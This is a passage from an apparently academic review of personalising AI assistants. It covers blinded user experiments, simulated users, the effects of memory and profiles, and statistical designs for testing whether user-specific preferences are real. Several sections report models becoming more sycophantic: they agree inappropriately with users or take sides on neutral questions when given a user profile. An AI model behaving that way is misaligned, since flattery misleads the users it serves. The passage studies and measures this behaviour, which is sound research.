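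Zhong and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in the values survey. They compared each model's answers after a demographic profile with its answers after a chat containing the same facts. GPT-5.1's two sets of answers about the same person were 15 to 18 percent closer together than its answers about different people. For the smaller Llama model, the figure was between 0.4 and 2.5 percent. When asked how much confidence a 57-year-old Serbian clerical worker had in elections, the Llama model chose the second-lowest of four options after the profile and the highest after a chat about careers. It also chose the highest after a chat about investments, but its written explanation was that the man had no confidence at all.

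## Blinded experiments with the people the assistant was adapted to

Most of the swapped-profile tests scored answers against old records or had another model judge them. A more direct test is to let people use an assistant adapted to them alongside one that isn't, without telling them which is which. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with assistants trained on the participants' past choices and the other with answers that drew on the participants' own memories.

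### Four assistants without names

For an experiment called PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back about two years after they had first rated AI replies. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, each tried four assistants that appeared only under labels such as "Model A":

- a generic model, which was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, just as Meta released it
- a pooled model, which was the same Llama after further training on all PRISM participants' choices together
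- a personalised model, which had the same training data but also learned a user embedding for each person
- a prompted model, which was an ordinary Llama with a description of the person in its instructions

The pooled model is the uniform policy that the personalised one has to beat. Its training method, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the score

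r(reply) = β × log(probability of the reply under the new model / probability under the original model)

Training therefore makes the replies people chose more likely and the ones they rejected less likely. The personalised model also mixes ten shared patterns using each user's weights, much as personalised reward models do. The result takes up ten tokens in front of the user's message. Half of the training objective used the person's own embedding, and half used a generic one that can serve new users.

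Each participant completed four trials. They could discuss anything in one, but had to discuss their values, a controversial subject or their emotional wellbeing in the others. In each trial, they wrote an opening message, saw replies from all four assistants and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

People picked the personalised model's opening reply 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled model's 28.5 percent, the generic model's 22.0 percent and the prompted model's 17.7 percent. The personalised model led the generic one by 9.8 percentage points, but pooled training alone accounted for 6.5 of those points.

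### Personalised against pooled training

The personalised model did better than the pooled one on every measure of preference, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The p-values below are corrected for comparing several pairs of models.

| Measure | Advantage of personalised over pooled | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening reply | 12% higher odds | 0.054 |
| Ranked first after the conversation | 6% higher odds | 0.31 |
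| Full ranking of the four models | 7% higher odds | 0.075 |
| Preference rating out of 100 | 1.46 points | 0.035 |
| Rating of how engaging the model was | 1.77 points | 0.018 |
| Hypothetical price for a weekly subscription | $0.10 | 0.052 |

These six results are not independent evidence, since they come from the same people judging the same models. The 95 percent interval for the preference rating runs from about 0.1 to 2.8 points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the personalised model would rank above the pooled one 51 percent of the time.

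The 1.46-point advantage also depends on how the researchers handled technical failures. In 6.7 percent of conversations, participants saw an error message in place of at least one reply, most often with the pooled model. A failure on the first reply lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these failures statistically. Leaving out the affected conversations instead reduces the advantage to 0.9 points, leaving out whole trials reduces it to 0.7, and including only the 399 people who never saw an error reduces it to 0.4. With a standard error of about 0.7, none of these three estimates is distinguishable from zero. The advantage in opening choices is more robust, with 12 or 13 percent higher odds after the researchers dropped the affected trials or people.

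Even a clear win for the personalised model would not have shown that the personal embeddings caused it. The two models had different training objectives, so the personalised one may have learned to give slightly better replies to everybody. Giving some participants a stranger's embedding, or the generic one, would have tested this, but the experiment included neither condition.

Participants couldn't reliably tell which model was personalised to them. When asked which opening reply felt most personalised, they chose the personalised model only slightly more often than the pooled one (p = 0.22). They chose the prompted model, which had a description of them, less often than the generic one. In 79.4 percent of trials, the reply that felt most personal was also the favourite, so people may call a reply personal because they like it.

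### Longer replies win

Both trained models wrote longer opening replies, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite.

| Odds of being the favourite opening reply, relative to the generic model | Before adjusting for length | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
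| Personalised | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Pooled | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Length therefore explains most of the benefit of training and nearly all of the penalty for prompting. It doesn't explain the small gap between the personalised and pooled models' opening replies, because those were about equally long. After the full conversation, the two models had the same adjusted odds of ranking first (1.19), and the gap in their ratings fell from 1.46 to 0.72 points.

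Kirk and colleagues take the personalised model's remaining advantage over the generic one as a sign that individual adaptation has benefits beyond longer text. But the pooled model, which was not adapted to individuals, also kept an advantage in rankings and ratings. The adjustment for length may also go too far, because a longer reply can be better when it contains more help, and people write more to a model they like, which makes the conversation longer.

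### Simulated participants

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users because testing on real ones is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, simulate each participant based on the person's demographics, their description of their values and their own statement of how an AI should behave.

The simulation reproduced the average results well. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order as real people did. When they read the real participants' conversations instead, they swapped the order of only the personalised and pooled models, which were nearly tied.

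The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. After reading a participant's four conversations, it identified that person's favourite model 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 percent of the time. When the simulated user held its own conversations, it matched the real person's favourite in only 32.3 percent of trials. Naming the personalised model every time would have been right in about 31 percent. (The comparison with 68.8 percent is unfair here, since a real person might also have preferred a different model after a different conversation.)

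The simulated users also behaved differently from real people. They ranked the model in the first position best 44.9 percent of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2 percent, while real people slightly preferred the last position. Simulated users tended to bring up remote work or universal basic income, whereas real people also asked about abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users resembled each other much more than real people did, which is a serious fault in a test of whether an assistant can adapt to individuals. Newer simulation methods may do better than GPT-4o with a profile.

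### Answers built on people's own memories

In *PRISM-X*, the prompted model received only an old profile. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested current models with fresher and more detailed information. Participants built an editable memory profile from their ChatGPT history, added events from the past month, and supplied recent queries. For each query, the researchers retrieved nine relevant memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one answer with those memories and one without. After quality checks, 821 judgements from 87 people remained.

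The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories. The ordinary instructions were to use them where relevant and appropriate. The conservative version allowed them only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, and the aggressive version encouraged using personal context whenever possible.

| Instructions and model | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same | Preferred the answer without |
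|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43.3% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary | 38.7% | 19.4% | 41.9% |
| Aggressive | 34.6% | 16.2% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 9.8% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 15.4% | 36.5% |

If each set of instructions accounted for about a third of the judgements, the gap between "with" and "without" has a standard error of roughly 5.5 points. In that case, the conservative and ordinary results are compatible with no difference. The 14.7-point preference against memory under aggressive instructions is harder to attribute to chance, although the true uncertainty is larger because each person contributed several judgements.

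The differences between models look bigger, with memory helping GPT-5.2 and Claude and hurting Gemini. But no weighted average of the three models' results gives the overall result for ordinary instructions, so the breakdown must cover a different set of judgements or contain an error. It is safer not to rely on the exact figures.

The researchers started with 100 queries per participant and had a language model rank the pairs of answers by how much the memories had changed the content. Participants saw only the top 15 pairs. This is a sensible way to study memory when it makes a difference, but we can learn little from it about everyday use, where the two answers would often be nearly the same. The selection could also have favoured the answers with memories or those without, since a large change may be an especially useful personal detail or an especially intrusive one.

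Automatic judges chose the answer with memory much more often than people did. In 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, people chose the answer with memory 45.0 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge with access to the memories, chose it 67.2 percent of the time, and a Skywork reward model chose it 81.1 percent of the time. A developer who relied on these judges would have concluded that memory was a clear success, but neither judge predicted people's choices much better than always picking the answer without memory.

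### When people prefer an answer that serves them worse

Even a clear preference for the adapted assistant would not show whether it helps. Peterson's students tended to like the teaching they learned least from, and people may similarly prefer an assistant that flatters them.

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the assistants' conversations on several traits, each on a ten-point scale. The two trained models together scored higher than the other two by 0.50 points on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 on acting like a friend, and 0.46 on giving specific answers. In conversations of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a preference rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with one 4.88 points higher. By that estimate, the increase in sycophancy corresponds to about 1.1 rating points and the increase in specificity to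 about 2.2. These are correlations, but they suggest that training on people's choices improved the answers by making them more specific, while also making them more flattering.

That is a drawback of training on short-term preferences, and the pooled model had it too. To find out what a profile adds, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. An automatic grader judged this and matched the majority of human labels about 92 percent of the time.

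Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from a base of roughly 22 percent. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase from the right user's profile fell to 3.87 points.

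So the models passed a version of the wrong-user control, in that they responded to something specific to the user, but their answers got worse. One possible reason is that the messages fitted the matching profiles, which could make a false claim look better informed. The test doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the users were synthetic and the messages were deliberately tempting.

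Users' desire for flattery does not fully explain this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three collections of human choices and found only a weak preference for agreement. In Community Alignment, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative in 15.8 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 14.3 percent. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by a margin of 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The two projects have different participants and ask for judgements differently, and either difference could explain the contrast.

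Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found an even stronger response to profiles. Some questions called for a neutral answer, but the user's profile included a preference for one side. When the researchers reversed that preference, 94.8 percent of the responses switched sides. Judged by a wrong-user control, this would be nearly perfect personalisation, even though the preference should not have affected the answers.

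They also tested whether profiles narrow the advice people receive. For each of 100 open-ended questions, they combined the suggestions from many answers into a list of about 20, then marked which ones would be useful to each of 50 fictional users. Averaged over 13 models, answers given without a profile included 81 percent of the useful suggestions, while answers given with one included 43 percent. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 87 to 34 percent. The missing suggestions depended partly on attributes such as gender, age and physical health, so two people could miss different options without knowing it.

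The size of this drop is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues estimated in a separate statistical analysis that a profile has an effect of only 5.5 percentage points. A shorter list can also be better. Someone who asks how to meet people in a new city may prefer five suggestions that suit them to sixteen that only might suit them. Human annotators' ratings of usefulness did not consistently fall as the answers changed more. The narrowing is most worrying when the profile leads the assistant to omit an option the user would have wanted to consider.

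Some of these problems look easier to fix than others. Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether the profile and memories were needed to answer the question. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91.0 on a scale where 100 means no irrelevant personal references. But its share of useful suggestions rose only from 31 to 39 percent, compared with 83 percent when it had no information about the user.

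### Why better personalisation might do more

Both experiments with real users may understate what personalisation could achieve. The personalised model in *PRISM-X* had only about six old conversations from each person and could represent each person's taste only as a mixture of ten shared patterns. PRISM's 50-word limit on replies also hid most differences in how much detail people like. Although most participants still endorsed their old statements about AI, their tastes in particular replies could have changed over two years.

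The comparison with pooled training may also have been too strict, making the personal embedding look less useful than it is. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who return to the same subjects give the pooled model clues about themselves. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of reply, the pooled model can learn to give that reply whenever religion comes up, without knowing who is asking. An assistant could then get some of the benefit of personalisation from the question alone.

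In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people rated the prompted model with 70 billion parameters about 6 points lower than the one with 8 billion. Adding a summary of the person's past choices to their demographics made no significant difference. However, the researchers had not tried to optimise the prompts, and the prompted models' short replies put them at a disadvantage. They expect prompting to work better with leading commercial models than with the ones they tested.

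The memory study better shows how much room there is for improvement. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 percent of comparisons, so an assistant that used memory only in those cases would do much better than one that always or never used it. The real room for improvement is smaller, because some of those preferences would change if people judged the answers again. Still, the study's reward model predicted strong preferences with 72.8 percent accuracy, well above the 55.0 percent for always leaving memory out.

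That reward model used the same weights for everyone. The strongest predictors that people would prefer the answer with memory were its having more headings and greater length, followed by the relevance of the memories to the question. People also disliked answers that assumed too much about them. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a uniform policy on when to use personal information, rather than from learning that different people want different things.

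Richer data would also require users' cooperation. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable they found different sources of personalisation. Sources that people provide deliberately, such as written instructions and ratings of answers, averaged 74. Sources that need no deliberate input, such as demographics, chat history, psychological traits and facial expressions, averaged 52.5. Participants thought their full chat history would be useful to an assistant, but they were less comfortable with its use and felt it gave them less control.

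## How to test whether a user-conditioned preference is real

*PRISM-X* never gave participants a stranger's embedding, and the memory study showed people only the answers that memory had changed most. Researchers can avoid such gaps more easily if they first write down what they think affects a single judgement.

### What goes into one rating

Suppose user u rates response r on occasion k. A simple model of the rating is

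rating = m_r + a_u + b_ur + e_urk

Here m_r is the response effect, or how much people in general like the response, and a_u is the user's tendency to rate everything high or low. The user-by-response effect, b_ur, is how much extra this user likes this response, and it is the only term that can justify treating users differently. The rest, e_urk, is noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

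The user's general generosity cancels out when the same person rates two responses. Let d be a user's rating of a step-by-step answer minus their rating of a brief one. Then

d_uk = μ + δ_u + e_uk

where μ is the average advantage of step-by-step answers and δ_u is user u's lasting departure from it. If δ_u has standard deviation σ and the noise has standard deviation s, the differences have a variance of σ² + s². When each person makes only one comparison, no analysis can divide that total. People with strong, permanent tastes and people who answer at random can produce exactly the same data.

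A second comparison separates the two, because the noise is new but the taste is not. The correlation between a person's first and second differences is

σ² / (σ² + s²)

which is 1 if all the variation is taste and 0 if it is all noise. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, count the available information for a trial in which 12 patients each compare two treatments three times. Of the 36 differences, one piece of information goes to the average effect, 11 go to differences between patients and 24 go to variation within patients. If each patient makes the comparison only once, the last number is zero.

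The result also depends on whether researchers repeat the same questions or use new ones. A user may consistently prefer a step-by-step answer to one question but want brief answers to most others. Suppose lasting taste for a style has a variance of 0.04, question-specific preference 0.36 and noise 0.64. Repeating identical pairs of answers gives a correlation of (0.04 + 0.36)/1.04, or 0.38, which looks like a fairly stable taste. Comparing the same styles on new questions, which are what an assistant faces, gives 0.04/1.04, or 0.04.

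### Repeated crossovers in medicine

Medical researchers call this design a repeated or replicate crossover, because each patient switches between treatments more than once. In *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate*, Hayes, Alhulaefi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 healthy men beetroot juice on four mornings, twice with plenty of nitrate and twice with almost none. The nitrate lowered systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 7 mmHg on average, and the men's true responses varied with a standard deviation of about 7 mmHg. Diastolic pressure fell by 6 mmHg on average, but the estimated standard deviation between men was only 3 mmHg and could easily have been zero. With only 15 men, the trial could not rule out real differences in diastolic response either.

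*The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* describes a larger Swedish trial in which each patient took four blood-pressure drugs, one at a time, and then took two of them again. Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs*. According to a summary by AkdÄ, the drug commission of the German Medical Association, the second round confirmed the first. Patients differed most in how amlodipine compared with candesartan or lisinopril. They hardly differed in how candesartan compared with lisinopril, which work in similar ways. How much people vary therefore depends on which two options are compared, and the same is probably true of an AI assistant's answers. For example, a user might have a strong personal taste for brevity and none for warmth.

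These trials are rare because they take a long time and cost a lot. They also assume that the effect of one treatment wears off before the next begins. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, points out that this may not hold for psychological therapy. Developers of assistants can collect ratings more easily, since people can judge dozens of answers in an hour. But someone who has learned how to write a formula from one answer can't unlearn it to try another, so a study of learning needs new material each time.

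### Testing for any variation at all

Before asking which profile predicts people's preferences, researchers can check whether those preferences differ between users by more than chance. If each user gave repeated judgments, researchers can pool all the differences, randomly reassign them to users thousands of times, and see whether the real users' averages vary more than the shuffled ones. If users judged different questions, the differences must be shuffled only within each question, since otherwise a question's difficulty could be mistaken for a user's taste.

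*Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (Ding, Feller and Miratrix, 2014) offers a test for experiments in which each person rates only one answer. Suppose half of 800 people rate a brief answer and half a step-by-step one, and the hypothesis is that step-by-step answers add exactly 0.2 to everyone's rating. Each person's rating of the other style would then be their actual rating plus or minus 0.2. Researchers can use these ratings to simulate the random assignment many times, recording how much the two groups' ratings differ in spread or shape each time, after allowing for the 0.2. If the real groups differ more than nearly all the simulated ones, a constant effect is implausible.

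The true average effect is unknown, and using an estimate in its place can give false positives, especially when ratings are skewed. Ding and colleagues therefore repeat the test for every value in a confidence interval for the average effect and keep the largest p-value, adding a small allowance in case the interval misses the true value. They applied this method to a large trial of Head Start, a US preschool programme, and found that the effects varied between children even after accounting for age, language background and initial skills.

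A positive result does not show what causes the variation, and it may reflect only the rating scale, particularly if many people already give one style the top mark. A negative result has the same weakness as the variability ratio in drug trials, so repeated measurements are better when researchers can get them.

### Testing whether the profile predicts it

The next test is whether a profile predicts the difference in people the model has never seen. Searching a profile for types and then testing those types on the same people produces spurious heterogeneity. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, avoid this by splitting the participants in two. In one half, any machine-learning method may search the profiles as freely as it likes and produce a formula, S, that predicts each person's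 effect. The researchers then freeze the formula and use the other half to estimate

effect = β₁ + β₂ × (S − average S)

β₁ is the average effect. β₂ is 1 if the predictions are right and 0 if they are noise. It is also 0 if everyone has the same effect, so a β₂ clearly above zero shows both that people differ and that the profile says something about how. In an illustration with 1,000 simulated people who all had the same effect, the learning method predicted sizeable differences in the first half, and the second half shrank most of them away.

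A single random split can give a favourable result by chance, and a researcher might be tempted to keep that split. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the whole procedure over many splits and double the median p-value. In *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, Imai and Li (2022) instead use each half in turn for learning and for testing, and calculate the extra uncertainty directly. Neither approach assumes that the learning method works well. If people give repeated ratings, all of a person's ratings must stay on the same side of the split, or the model can identify that person.

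*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proposes a related measure. The measure ranks people by predicted benefit, compares the average effect among those at the top with the average for everyone, and combines these comparisons over different cut-offs. If the ranking is unrelated to benefit, the measure is zero. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence that effects varied between people in two large trials of blood-pressure treatment, but clear evidence that they did in a large marketing trial.

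All three methods can give a positive result even when the same style is best for everyone. In the invented example where step-by-step answers gained novices 1.4 points and experts 0.2, β₂ would be positive and the ranking would work, yet everyone should get step-by-step answers. Researchers need to estimate the effect within each group to see whether the best style changes. Imai and Li, like Chernozhukov and colleagues, sort people into groups by predicted effect and estimate the real effect in each one. Conditioning makes sense only if the effect is below zero in at least one group and above zero in another.

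An average gain from personalisation can hide losses in some groups. In *When Personalization Harms Performance* (2022), Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun found that giving medical prediction models attributes such as a patient's group often failed to improve predictions for some of the groups that supplied the information. Training one additional model is enough to check for this. However, *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) shows that testing whether personalisation helps every group becomes unreliable as the number of attributes grows, because the groups shrink quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups, so a study of 4,000 users would have about four people in each.

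An apparent difference between people can also be a difference between the places they come from. In 1941, Anderson reported that, in arithmetic, drill suited able pupils and teaching for meaning suited weaker ones. According to Preacher and Sterba, Cronbach and Webb reanalysed the data in 1975 and found no significant interaction between teaching method and ability within classrooms. There were too few classrooms to estimate an interaction between classrooms. A company that recruited its experts from one workplace and its novices from another could similarly mistake a difference between workplaces for a difference in expertise.

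### What perfect matching is worth

Even a real, predictable difference may not be worth acting on. Suppose the personal advantage of step-by-step answers, μ + δ_u, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that μ is positive. The best uniform policy gives everyone step-by-step answers, which earns μ over giving everyone brief ones. Perfect matching gives brief answers to the people who prefer them, so each user contributes their personal advantage if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a bell curve, the average of that is

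μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area to its left. Subtracting μ gives the value of matching:

gain = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

The bars allow for brief answers being better on average. Shchetkina and Berman derive the same result in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024).

Take μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, both in standard deviations of the ratings. About 16 percent of users would be better off with brief answers, which sounds like a good reason to personalise. The gain is

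0.2 × 0.242 − 0.2 × 0.159 ≈ 0.017

If people vary just as much but the average difference is zero (μ = 0), the gain from matching is 0.2 × 0.399, or about 0.080. That is nearly five times the gain in the first case, where most people who prefer brief answers prefer them only slightly.

In the beetroot trial, systolic pressure fell by about 7 mmHg on average, and the standard deviation of that fall between men was also about 7 mmHg. If those estimates are right, the same formula gives a gain of only 0.6 mmHg from leaving out the men who don't benefit instead of giving the juice to everyone, which is less than the 2 mmHg that Hayes and colleagues treated as the smallest difference that matters to health.

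The bell curve is an assumption, and a small group with a strong opposite preference would make matching more valuable. Without it, the gain can't exceed

(√(μ² + σ²) − |μ|) / 2

or 0.041 when μ and σ are both 0.2. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* (2022) proves a looser limit of the same kind, which researchers can apply to published trials.

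Shchetkina and Berman also explain where σ comes from. If people's lasting satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1 with either style and the two correlate at ρ, then σ = √(2(1 − ρ)). A σ of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, so the people who like one style are almost exactly the people who like the other. They tested their model on two large experiments with text messages encouraging flu vaccination. Choosing among 22 messages for each person improved on the best single message by 4 percent in one experiment, and choosing among 19 improved on it by 18 percent in the other. People's responses varied more in the second, largely because the researchers had more relevant information about them, including past vaccinations. But according to the model, the most effective way to improve results in both experiments would be to find messages that appealed to different people. An assistant's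 developers might likewise gain more from making its styles more different than from collecting more information about each user.

### Choosing the baseline

The formula compares matching with the best uniform policy, and a weaker baseline can reverse the conclusion. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, compare a rule with one that treats the same share of people at random. This baseline makes sense because treatments often cost money, and a rule that treats 80 percent of people may look better than one that treats 20 percent simply because it treats more of them.

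However, this comparison is too easy to pass when the answer styles take similar resources to produce. In the invented example where step-by-step answers suit everyone, giving brief answers to experts does 0.3 better than giving them to a random half of users, but still 0.1 worse than giving everyone step-by-step answers. Beating the random baseline shows that the rule tracks a difference between users, but the rule must also beat the uniform baseline to show that acting on that difference is useful.

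The same question applies to the Swedish drug trial. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment*, the plan for a later trial, describes a modelled gain of 4.4 mmHg from giving each patient their own best drug instead of "a fixed choice". That is a large gain, but it would be smaller relative to giving everyone the best single drug, unless the fixed choice was already that drug. According to the plan, doctors still lack good guidance on how to personalise treatment, so the differences between patients are real but not yet easy to use.

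### Shrinking personal estimates

No assistant knows a user's taste perfectly. If a user has made m comparisons with an average difference of d̄_u, the best estimate of their personal advantage is

μ + w(d̄_u − μ), where w = σ² / (σ² + s²/m)

This formula expresses partial pooling, which statisticians also call shrinkage. The weight w determines how much the estimate relies on the user's own record rather than everybody else's.

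With σ = 0.2 and s = 1, w is 0.04 after one comparison, 0.5 after 25 and 0.8 after 100. Suppose μ is 0.2 and someone has preferred brief answers by an average of 0.1 over 25 comparisons. The estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2), or 0.05, so the assistant should still give them step-by-step answers. After 25 comparisons, it should switch only if their average preference for brief answers exceeds 0.2. If a profile has passed the test on new people, the assistant can shrink the estimate towards the average for users with similar profiles instead of the average for everyone.

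The shrunken estimates also vary less than the true tastes, with a standard deviation of σ√w instead of σ, so replacing σ with σ√w in the formula gives the gain from matching on these estimates. The same calculation works for a profile, with w as the share of the variation in taste that the profile explains.

| Average advantage of one style | Gain with perfect knowledge | Gain with 25 comparisons per user | Gain with a profile that explains a quarter of the variation |
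|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Even a rough profile captures half of the possible gain when the styles are equally good on average, but almost none when one style is clearly better. In that case, the profile rarely identifies a user with enough certainty to justify switching away from the better style.

### A complete study for novices and experts

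Suppose a company wants its assistant to read a user's past chats, decide whether the user is a novice or an expert in spreadsheets, and answer accordingly. A pilot should first try several styles on all users, including a hybrid that gives a short answer followed by the steps. If novices and experts both like the hybrid at least as much as the style meant for them, the company can end the pilot and use the hybrid for everyone.

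Before collecting data, the researchers publish a plan with their hypothesis. They predict that users labelled novices will rate step-by-step answers higher than brief ones, and that users labelled experts will do the reverse. Matching answers to user type beats both giving everyone step-by-step answers and giving everyone brief ones only if both predictions hold. The researchers also set out in the plan the questions, the analysis and the smallest difference that would matter.

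**Participants and labels.** The researchers use a knowledge test to identify novices and experts, and recruit equal numbers of each from the same workplaces. The assistant labels each person based on their past chats, without seeing their test result. People who score in between also take part, but only so the researchers can estimate how the rule would affect them.

Each participant receives answers to 32 spreadsheet questions, 16 in each of two sessions two weeks apart. The questions come in pairs of similar difficulty, drawn at random from a large pool, and a coin toss decides which question in each pair gets the brief answer. Participants rate every answer and use it to complete a short task. Nobody tells them that the answers differ in style or that the study is about expertise. A few answers from the first session reappear in the second to measure how consistently people rate identical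 text.

**Sample size.** Suppose novices truly prefer step-by-step answers by 0.1 standard deviations and experts prefer brief ones by the same amount. If 80 percent of labels are right, the difference within each labelled group falls to 0.06. Suppose also that tastes within each type have a standard deviation of 0.2, and that two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.5, so the difference within one pair of questions has a noise variance of 1. The variance of one person's average over 16 pairs is then

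0.04 + 0.006 + 1/16 ≈ 0.109

where 0.006 comes from mislabelled people. For 90 percent power in each group, the true difference must be 3.24 standard errors, so the number of people needed with each label is

0.109 × (3.24 / 0.06)² ≈ 318

About 640 people in total would give a roughly 81 percent chance that both halves of the hypothesis succeed. If each person answered one pair of questions instead of 16, the study would need about 6,100 people. Each additional repeat would help less, because repeats reduce noise but not the real variation between people.

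**Held-out users and a fair baseline.** The researchers use ratings from a separate group of about 320 people to decide how much evidence of expertise the assistant needs before it switches styles, and to choose the best uniform style. If the company also trains the assistant on these ratings, it should train a pooled version on the same ratings with the same method. None of these steps use data from the 640 people in the main study.

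Because coin tosses decided the styles, the researchers can score any rule with the ratings they already have, by averaging those for answers whose style matched the rule's choice. They should also weight the results to match the real mix of users. If only one user in ten is an expert, 69 percent of the people labelled experts will be novices. That group will prefer step-by-step answers by about 0.04 on average, so a rule that succeeded in the balanced study would make the assistant worse.

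The same ratings can show which information in a profile the assistant uses. The researchers replace the user's chats with a stranger's, matched for subject and length, and score the styles the rule would have chosen from them. They do this with one stranger who has the same level of expertise as the user and another who has the opposite level. If the rule responds to expertise, it should do about as well with the first stranger's chats as with the user's own, and worse with the second's.

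The researchers check that the analysis could find a preference of this size by planting one in copies of the data. They first shuffle the profiles among users. They then alter the ratings so that a random half of users prefer one style by 0.1 and the rest prefer the other by the same amount, and add a clue to each profile that identifies the user's preferred style correctly 80 percent of the time. The full analysis should find the planted preference in about four out of five copies, and should almost never find a preference in copies where none was planted. The size of the planted preference matters because the tastes Eldagla and colleagues planted were much stronger and more consistent than real ones are likely to be.

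Comparing the two sessions gives an overall test for variation in people's tastes. If tastes within each type have a standard deviation of 0.2, people's average differences in the two sessions should correlate at about 0.24, which a study of 640 people would almost certainly detect. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.07, and the study would miss it about half the time.

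| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The analysis usually misses the planted preference | No conclusion until the researchers improve the method or collect more data |
| The sessions don't correlate and neither label predicts a preference | One style for everyone. If the estimates are near zero, any gain from using the labels is probably below 0.02 |
| The sessions correlate, but the labels predict nothing | Asking users which style they want or learning it from their own ratings, but not guessing it from expertise |
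| Both groups prefer the same style, one more strongly | That style for everyone |
| The groups prefer opposite styles, but the rule loses once weighted to the real mix of users | Better labels, or using the rule only where experts are common |
| The rule beats the best uniform style in the real mix, but does as well with chats from a stranger at the opposite level | A search for what the rule is really using, before anyone calls it expertise |
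| The rule beats the best uniform style and fails with chats from a stranger at the opposite level | Conditioning on expertise for spreadsheet questions. If a same-level stranger's chats work equally well, the assistant needs only the label and not the history |
| Ratings show a crossover but task scores don't | Letting users choose a style they like, but no claim that matching helps them work or learn |

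A different team then needs to replicate any positive result with new users, who ask their own questions, and the company's current model. If the company pursued this hypothesis because it did best among several, the second team should plan for a smaller effect and therefore recruit more people.
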